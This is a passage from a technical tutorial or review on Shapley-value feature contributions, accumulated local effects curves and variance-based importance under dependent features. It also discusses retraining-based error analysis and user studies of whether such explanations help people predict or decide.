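In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by contribution, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. This was almost bound to happen, because the model is linear in the log-odds and the marginal contribution β_i(x_i − E[X_i]) is exactly how much the log-odds fall when feature i is set to its average. The result still matters to an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form caused the refusal, though in real life changing one entry may change others.

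In the second setting, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a type of linear regression that tends to select one feature from a related group and leave out the rest. Conditional contributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones because they spread credit to related genes that the Lasso had left out. This would be useful to a scientist looking for candidate genes to test in the laboratory.

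However, switching to Elastic Net achieved much the same result. This linear regression shares weight among related features, and its marginal contributions also recovered more of the genes than the Lasso's did. Fitting and tuning it took seconds, whereas estimating the matrices for the conditional contributions took six hours on a laptop. For linear models, it may therefore be better to change the model than to compute conditional contributions.

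*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which sets the known features as Janzing and colleagues do but lets the change affect the other features as it would in the world. For f = x1, the contribution of the unused x2 is ρ·x2/2 if x2 causes x1, and zero if x1 causes x2 or a common cause drives both. The causal values equal the marginal ones under a common cause, and the conditional ones if the two features influence each other in a cycle. This settles part of the dispute, but only for analysts who know the causal structure.

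### Accumulated local effects

For curves, another method avoids most of the unrealistic rows without giving credit to unused features. Apley first considers averaging the predictions of real rows whose x1 is close to q, but this mixes the features' effects. If x1 and x2 are equal, the curve for x2 in the model f = x1 is a line with a slope of 1, even though the model doesn't use x2. In the model x1 + x2, both curves have a slope of 2. In regression, this problem is called omitted variable bias.

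Apley's solution is to average changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. His accumulated local effects (ALE) curve takes five steps:

1. Divide the range of feature i into intervals, usually with the same number of rows in each.
2. For every row, set the feature to the upper end of the row's own interval and query the model, then do the same with the lower end, and subtract.
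3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains q.
5. Subtract the curve's own average over the data.

For a smooth model and very narrow intervals, the uncentred curve is

∫ E[∂f/∂x_i | X_i = z] dz, from the lowest value of the feature up to q.

Each row moves only a short distance from its real position, so the model is rarely queried far from its training data. The differences also isolate the effect of feature i, because the other features stay the same between the two queries. The method needs two predictions per row, or 400 for 200 rows, while a partial dependence curve with 21 grid values needs 4,200.

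For g, the slope in x1 is 1 + 10(x1 − x2), which equals 1 on the real rows, so the ALE curve is q. The curve for x2 is flat at zero. Below are the curves of x1 for the four models that agree on every real row:

| Model | Short formula | Its average over the data | ALE | Mean conditional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | q | 0 | q | q/2 |
| x1 + 5(x1 − x2)² | q + 5q² + 5/3 | 10/3 | q | q/2 |
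| x1 + 5(x1 − x2)³ | 6q + 5q³ | 0 | q | q/2 |
| 6x1 − 5x2 | 6q | 0 | 6q | q/2 |

Conditional contributions depend only on predictions for real rows, so they are the same for all four models. The short formula depends heavily on hybrids and gives four different curves. ALE is in between. It doesn't depend on the models' predictions far from the data, but it does use their slopes right next to the data, which is why the last model's curve is 6q. When two features are exact copies, no curve can show from the data which one is responsible for the effect. Apley's example adds just enough noise to make the two effects distinguishable.

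In the running example with x1 = x2, the ALE curves for x1 and x2 are both q²/2 − 1/6. Together with the curve q for x3 and the average prediction of 1/3, they add up to x1² + x3, the correct prediction for every real row. The short formula gave flat lines at −1/3.

Each step of an ALE curve uses only the rows in one interval, which is about ten rows if there are 200 rows and 20 intervals. Heiß and colleagues found that ALE is particularly sensitive to sample size. Fewer intervals give steadier averages but add a discretisation bias, because the method treats the change across a whole interval as a local effect. In sparse regions, an interval with a fixed number of rows can also be wide, so ALE again evaluates the model at points away from the data.

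An ALE curve is an average, so it hides interactions just as the mean contribution curve does. In the running example, the ALE curve for x1 is flat when the features are independent. ALE also estimates the slope in each interval from different rows, so the rise from one end of the curve to the other is not the change that any particular row would show if its feature value moved across the whole range.

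### The standard deviation under dependence

When features depend on one another, the grey line no longer measures a feature's share of the variance of the predictions. That interpretation relies on splitting the variance into a separate part for each group of features, and Zhu and Apley point out that this split applies only to independent features. With dependent features, the parts can be correlated, so their variances no longer add up to the total.

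The reading can fail badly, as it does for the model 6x1 − 5x2 with x1 = x2. The main-effect and total-effect variances are both 12 for x1 and both 8.33 for x2, but the variance of the predictions is only 1/3, so x1 would account for 3,600% of it.

Half the pooled variance also no longer estimates the total-effect variance T_i. The earlier result requires a row's own value of feature i to be an independent draw once the other features are fixed, but in the running example with x1 = x2, the other features determine x1. The correct T_1 is 0.111. Half the pooled variance is 0.1, and half the mean squared difference, which Jansen's estimator uses, is 0.156.

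The row-by-row check is more robust because it never uses the row's original value. It gives T_1 = 0.111 and V_1 = 0, so interactions account for all of x1's effect. This is true of the formula x1·x2 + x3, but on real rows the predictions equal x1² + x3, which is additive. A nonzero gap between T_i and V_i therefore indicates that the model contains an interaction somewhere among the hybrids, but not that the interaction affects any real prediction. A gap of zero still means that feature i has no interactions, even among the hybrids.

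Zhu and Apley do not think importance measures should add up to the variance of the predictions. Suppose a linear model has two equal coefficients and its features have a strong negative correlation. The predictions hardly vary, so if the measures had to add up to this variance, both features would get almost no importance, although changing either one alone still moves the prediction. That effect becomes visible if someone later controls the two features separately. For an additive model, they would use the variance of each feature's own term, which is 12 for x1 above. They also warn that conditional importance measures can make a strong feature look weak because a related feature carries the same information.

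### Choosing by purpose

If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional contributions are equal and the choice does not matter. Otherwise it depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Purpose | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| find out how this model reacts when someone changes an input, for example to debug it or explain a refusal | marginal contributions and the mean contribution curve | predictions for unrealistic rows |
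| see the model's typical response to a feature near the data | ALE | noisy with few rows, hides interactions |
| find features that carry information about the prediction, including proxies the model does not use | conditional contributions | needs a model of the dependence, shares change when redundant features are added |
| predict what happens if someone changes a feature in the world | causal Shapley values | needs a known causal structure, and the model must reflect it |

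The marginal version is the natural starting point for Štrumbelj and Kononenko's regression curves because the aim is to understand a particular model. Modelling the dependence between features is not worth the effort before we know whether it matters.

The analyst can run the zero-average check and draw the ALE curve next to the mean contribution curve. If the average is near zero and the two curves agree, the hybrids probably haven't distorted the contributions much. If the curves disagree, the ALE curve is the safer description of how the model treats real rows, and the mean contribution curve shows what the model would do with inputs unlike any in its training data.

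According to Jullum and colleagues, nearly all packages in 2025 still computed only marginal contributions, and the one TreeSHAP variant that aims to compute conditional contributions is often severely biased. Their package, *shapr*, now offers causal contributions as well as conditional ones. In the package guide, Jullum, Lingjærde and colleagues describe methods beyond the original four, including decision trees and a neural network that can handle categorical features. Users can also skip the sampling and fit a regression that predicts the model's output from the known features alone.

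Recent papers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional contributions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends marginal contributions for sparse models and conditional ones for highly correlated inputs. That rule doesn't settle the choice for the gene experiment, where the model was sparse and the inputs were correlated, so the choice had to depend on the purpose of the analysis. In 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still called the choice controversial and calculated both versions for its prediction tasks on US census data.

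## Testing the curves against retrained models and human readers

Even with enough samples and independent features, a mean contribution curve describes the model it came from, and it describes the process that produced the data only as well as the model learned that process. An analyst can examine what the model learned by retraining it and comparing the curves. Experiments with readers are needed to determine whether contributions and curves help people understand a model.

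### Accurate explanations of wrong models

One of the artificial data sets that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used in 2010 has 2,000 instances and four features, none of which is related to the class. They let a neural network overfit these data, and it predicted the class correctly half the time, no better than chance. A support vector machine also found patterns in this noise. The contributions to its predictions show those patterns accurately, although the patterns do not exist outside the training data. Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider this the correct behaviour for an explanation method.

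The opposite mistake occurs when a model cannot learn a real pattern. In another of their data sets, the class depends on whether an odd number of the first three features equal 1. Logistic regression cannot represent this rule, so the features' contributions to its predictions are negligible. Someone who read these contributions as a description of the data would conclude that no feature matters.

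The neural network with small curves for the irrelevant features A4 and A5 is a milder case because it predicts the class well. With real data, models often disagree and nobody knows the rule that generated the data. For a woman travelling third class on the Titanic, a naive Bayes model predicts a 67% chance of survival. A neural network predicts a lower chance because third class has a much larger negative contribution in that model. Both explanations can accurately describe their own models. Accuracy on new passengers would help in choosing between the models, but it would not show whether the chosen model is right about third class.

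### Comparing curves from retrained models

If a curve reflects a quirk of one training set, it should change when the model learns from another. To measure this, the analyst trains the same type of model on M different training sets and draws all M curves on the same grid, with the same background rows. Write ψ^(m)(q) for the height of the m-th curve at q and ψ̄(q) for the average of the M heights. The variance across retrained models is

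Σ [ψ^(m)(q) − ψ̄(q)]² / (M − 1).

Few analysts can collect M fresh data sets, so they usually resample the rows they have or leave out a different part each time. Models trained on overlapping rows resemble one another more than models trained on fresh data, so the spread across them tends to be too small.

Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression to 200 rows of the running example, where the target is x1·x2 + x3. The regression has no interaction term, so the product acts as noise, and the slope of the unused feature x4 varies across training sets with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.04. A slope of 0.04 from a single fit would look like a small real effect, but refitting on ten different training sets would show the slope changing sign.

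Heiß and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with more flexible models. They trained an overfitted spline model, which adds up smooth curves for single features and surfaces for pairs, on 30 separate data sets. For a feature with no effect, the curves were typically about 0.11 away from zero, but their average was only 0.02 away. With a well-tuned version of the model, the typical distance fell to 0.02. For comparison, the true function had a standard deviation of about 2.3.

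### Where the error of a curve comes from

A stable curve can still be wrong. Heiß and colleagues compare each curve with the one that the true process would give, where the true process is the average outcome for each combination of feature values. They then split the average squared error:

squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

- Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible training sets. It arises when a type of model systematically misses part of the process.
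- Estimation bias comes from the way the analyst computes the curve, for example from reusing training rows or from wide intervals in an ALE curve.
- Model variance is the change in the curve from one training set to another.
- Estimation variance is the sampling error from using a limited number of rows to draw the curve.

For partial dependence, and so also for the mean contribution curve, the model bias at q is the bias of the model's predictions averaged over the other features, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The linear regression above does not capture the product x1·x2, yet its curve for x1 is correctly flat on average, because its error at (q, x2) is −q·x2, which averages to zero over x2. The mean curve can therefore be correct even when the model has not learned the process.

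The simulations used three known functions. The first was x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, with normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2. The second was Friedman1, a standard test function with seven independent features, and the third was a physics formula for interfering waves. All three settings included two irrelevant features. For each, Heiß and colleagues drew data sets of 1,250 and 10,000 rows and trained spline models and boosted trees, both in a well-tuned and a deliberately overfitted version. They repeated everything 30 times and compared the centred curves with the true ones at nearly 100 grid points.

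For the correlated features, the true partial dependence curve of x1 is simply q, and the true ALE curve is q + 0.45(q² − 1). The table gives the errors of the well-tuned models when the analyst draws the curves with held-out rows:

| Curve for x1 | Squared error, 1,250 rows | Part due to bias | Squared error, 10,000 rows | Part due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, splines | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
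| Partial dependence, boosted trees | 0.301 | 0.289 | 0.180 | 0.176 |
| ALE, boosted trees | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

With 1,250 rows, the boosted trees' partial dependence curves had a standard deviation of 0.11 across training sets but were typically 0.54 away from the true curve. An analyst who plotted many retrained curves would see a narrow band in the wrong place. Eight times as much data narrowed the band but reduced the bias only to 0.42.

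The likely cause is that partial dependence queries the trees on combinations of x1 and x2 that the training data hardly contain. ALE mostly avoids these combinations, and the spline model predicts well on them because it can represent the true function exactly. Such a bias can be revealed by drawing the curve for a different type of model, but not by retraining the same type. If the two curves differ by much more than their spreads, at least one model is wrong about the process.

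The simulations also show that a standard error based only on redrawing background rows can miss most of the variation. For a feature with an interaction in the Friedman1 function, the tuned boosted trees' partial dependence curves had a total variance of 0.0217 when drawn with the training rows. Retraining accounted for 0.0209, or 96%. For ALE curves drawn with held-out rows, retraining accounted for only 21% of the variance, because each interval contained few rows.

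### Training rows or held-out rows

Heiß and colleagues compared three ways to use the same n rows. An analyst can train on all of them and draw the curve with all of them, or train on 80% and draw the curve with the remaining 20%. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst trains five models, each on a different 80% of the rows, draws each model's curve with the rows it did not see, and averages the five curves. The squared errors for x1 in the correlated setting, with 1,250 rows and tuned models, were:

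| Model and curve | Training rows | Held-out rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splines, partial dependence | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
| Splines, ALE | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
| Boosted trees, partial dependence | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| Boosted trees, ALE | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.032 |

Held-out rows gave the largest error in every case, partly because the split leaves only 1,000 rows for training and 250 for drawing the curve. The experiment compares ways of using a fixed number of rows. An analyst who already has a trained model and a large separate data set can use that data set without losing accuracy.

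Cross-validation helped most with overfitted models. For the overfitted boosted trees, the variance of the partial dependence curve for x2 was 0.226 with training rows, 0.242 with held-out rows and 0.129 with cross-validation. The cross-validated curve averages five models, none of which is the one in use. It is better for learning about the process, but an analyst who has to explain one deployed model should draw that model's own curve.

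The study covers only two types of model and functions with a few features, so its error sizes may not apply to larger problems. The finding about bias applies more generally, because the spread across refits never measures errors that all the refits share.

A curve that matches the process can still lead to a bad decision. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues describe a case from 2015 in which a model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. The pattern was real, because hospitals typically treated these patients more aggressively. The contribution of asthma would probably stay negative after every retraining and in other types of model. A doctor who read it as a causal effect might withhold the treatment that lowered the risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore advise reading contributions as associations the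 model has learned.

### The experiment with 122 students

In their 2013 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko also ran a test with students to see whether contributions help people predict what a model will do. Each student received seven instances with the model's predictions and then predicted the output for four new ones, using only pencil and paper. They had eight minutes for each set of instances.

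In the easier of the two tasks, the model predicted a cricket's chirps per minute from its length, the humidity and the temperature, and only temperature mattered. In the harder one, it predicted the percentage of insects killed from the type and amount of insecticide and the temperature, and temperature was irrelevant. The students did not know how the features affected the prediction. When a set included explanations, each feature value in the seven solved instances came with its contribution. For a cricket at 12 degrees with a prediction of 52 chirps, for example, the contributions were 0 for length, 0 for humidity and −60 for temperature. Because of the zeros, the student can ignore two of the three columns. In the insecticide task, the student still has to combine two effects.

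All 122 participants studied computer science. Of these, 56 first-year students did one task twice, first without explanations and then with them. The other 66 (52 first-year students and 14 fourth-year students with data mining experience) did one task without explanations and then the other task with them.

For each test instance, Štrumbelj and Kononenko ranked the students' prediction errors from smallest to largest, so that a few wild guesses would not dominate the results. The last column of the table shows the chance, calculated from the difference in ranks, that a randomly chosen student with explanations made a smaller error than a randomly chosen student without them. This chance would be 50% if explanations made no difference.

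| Group | Task | Mean rank without | Mean rank with | Chance of a smaller error with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task twice | crickets | 36.0 | 20.0 | 79% |
| Same task twice | insecticide | 29.5 | 26.5 | 55% |
| Two tasks, first year | crickets | 30.75 | 21.25 | 68% |
| Two tasks, first year | insecticide | 28.25 | 23.75 | 59% |
| Two tasks, fourth year | crickets | 7.75 | 6.62 | 58% |
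| Two tasks, fourth year | insecticide | 8.30 | 5.70 | 69% |

(The paper labels the first two rows as part of the two-task variant, but their 28 students per task match the 56 who did one task twice.)

The students made smaller errors with explanations in all six comparisons, and the paper reports every difference as statistically significant. But the smallest p-value, 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, is lower than a paired test on 28 students can produce. The test probably treated each student's four answers as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The fourth-year results come from only seven students per cell.

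The main weakness is that the set with explanations always came second. Students who repeated a task had already spent eight minutes on it, so they might have improved without the explanations. Štrumbelj and Kononenko reply that the two-task variant controls for this, because those students saw new instances when they received explanations. They concede that participants could still have "matured" between the two sets, but consider this unlikely because the tasks were simple and the time was short.

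The reply addresses practice on a particular task but not practice in general. After one set, a student knows how the exercise works and may suspect that some columns are irrelevant. The results are also inconclusive. On the cricket task, the benefit was larger for students who repeated the task, as expected if practice helped, but on the insecticide task it was slightly smaller. Giving a random half of the students the explanations first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the explanations.

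### Agreement among oncologists

The Ljubljana group also tried the explanations with doctors. In *Explanation and reliability of prediction models*, Štrumbelj, Bosnić and colleagues (2010) applied them to predictions of breast cancer recurrence, using data on 1,023 patients from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana. Kononenko and colleagues describe the task as predicting recurrence over the next 20 years.

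In one example from the 2010 paper on classifiers, a random forest predicted that a patient's cancer would probably not return. The low number of lymph nodes containing cancer contributed most in favour of this prediction, and the only sizeable contribution against it came from the high proportion of removed nodes that were affected. According to the 2018 chapter by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, oncologists agreed with the direction and size of the contributions in 95% of cases and said the explanations increased their trust in the predictions.

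The doctors' agreement is good evidence that the models had learned medically plausible patterns and that doctors could read the explanations. It is weaker evidence that the explanations help. Doctors will tend to agree with contributions that match what they already know, so a model that had learned something new and correct would score worse. Agreement also does not show whether the explanations improved the doctors' decisions. Testing that would require a comparison with doctors who saw only the prediction.

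### Can readers predict the model?

Like the student experiment, later experiments have tested understanding by asking people to predict a model's output. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, recruited 340 people for a study with 27,600 trials. Participants saw the six features of a wine or a mushroom, along with an explanation of a neural network's behaviour. The explanation was a linear formula showing each feature's weight, a decision tree, or a combination of the two.

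The weights helped most with the wines, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. Participants did worse at changing a feature to switch the prediction than at predicting the output. The weights describe the model as a whole, so they are closer to mean contribution curves than to the explanations the students saw. The wine and mushroom results suggest that additive explanations work best for nearly additive models, and an analyst can check how additive a model is with the uninterpreted variation ratio.

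Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, examined how accurate an explanation has to be. They showed 200 people curves over time that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly determined the class. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then classified 20 more without it. In four randomly assigned groups, the heatmap overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%:

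| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions of the AI's class | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed near chance while others did very well. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show how much the explanations helped overall. The heatmap errors were shifts in position, unlike the random errors in sampled contributions. The results do suggest that an accurate explanation is not enough if readers cannot work out the rule from it.

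### Do readers make better decisions?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested how well people make decisions with a model's help, rather than how well they predict its output. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw the model's score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and a short text about the main reasons, and decided whether each case was risky. Each participant reviewed cases with different versions of Shapley values and some without any explanation, in random order.

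No version reliably improved accuracy. The study reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome, such as a correct decision, with and without the explanation. A ratio of 1 means no effect. For clarity, the comparison is with the average of all the explanations. Four of the eight versions correspond to definitions that come up with the Ljubljana method:

| Source of the missing values | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Higher clarity |
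|---|---|---|---|
| uniform distribution, as in the 2010 paper | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| each feature drawn separately, as in the 2013 paper | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| whole background rows, as in most software | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| conditional on the known values | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

None of the accuracy ratios differs significantly from 1. Analysts found the 2013 definition significantly clearer than average and the uniform one less clear. Conditional contributions and two versions not in the table raised analysts' confidence but not their accuracy. According to the study, this poses a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

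The null result does not rule out a moderate effect. For the 2013 definition, the 95% interval for the accuracy ratio runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If an analyst decides correctly in 80% of cases without explanations, the interval corresponds to 77% to 87% with them. The participants saw the model's score in every condition, so the explanations could help only by showing them when to trust it. The 122 students had no score for the test instances and had to work out the model's behaviour, so the two results do not contradict each other.

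*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found a similar split in loan decisions. The type of explanation affected how well participants felt they understood the AI and the explanation itself, but not how well they felt they understood the loan application.

Such ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In a survey for *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople rated SHAP charts as easier to understand when a generated text explained them in context, while experts gained little from the text. The survey did not test whether the laypeople had understood the model. Baer and colleagues found that ratings correlated with performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so people who received faulty explanations could not judge how well they understood the AI.

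Readers in these experiments never saw a mean contribution curve with a standard deviation beside it. A direct test could randomly assign people to see the curves alone, the curves with standard deviations, or no plot, and then ask them to predict how the output changes when one feature changes. The running example would be hard for people who see only the curves, because x1 and the unused x4 have the same flat line.
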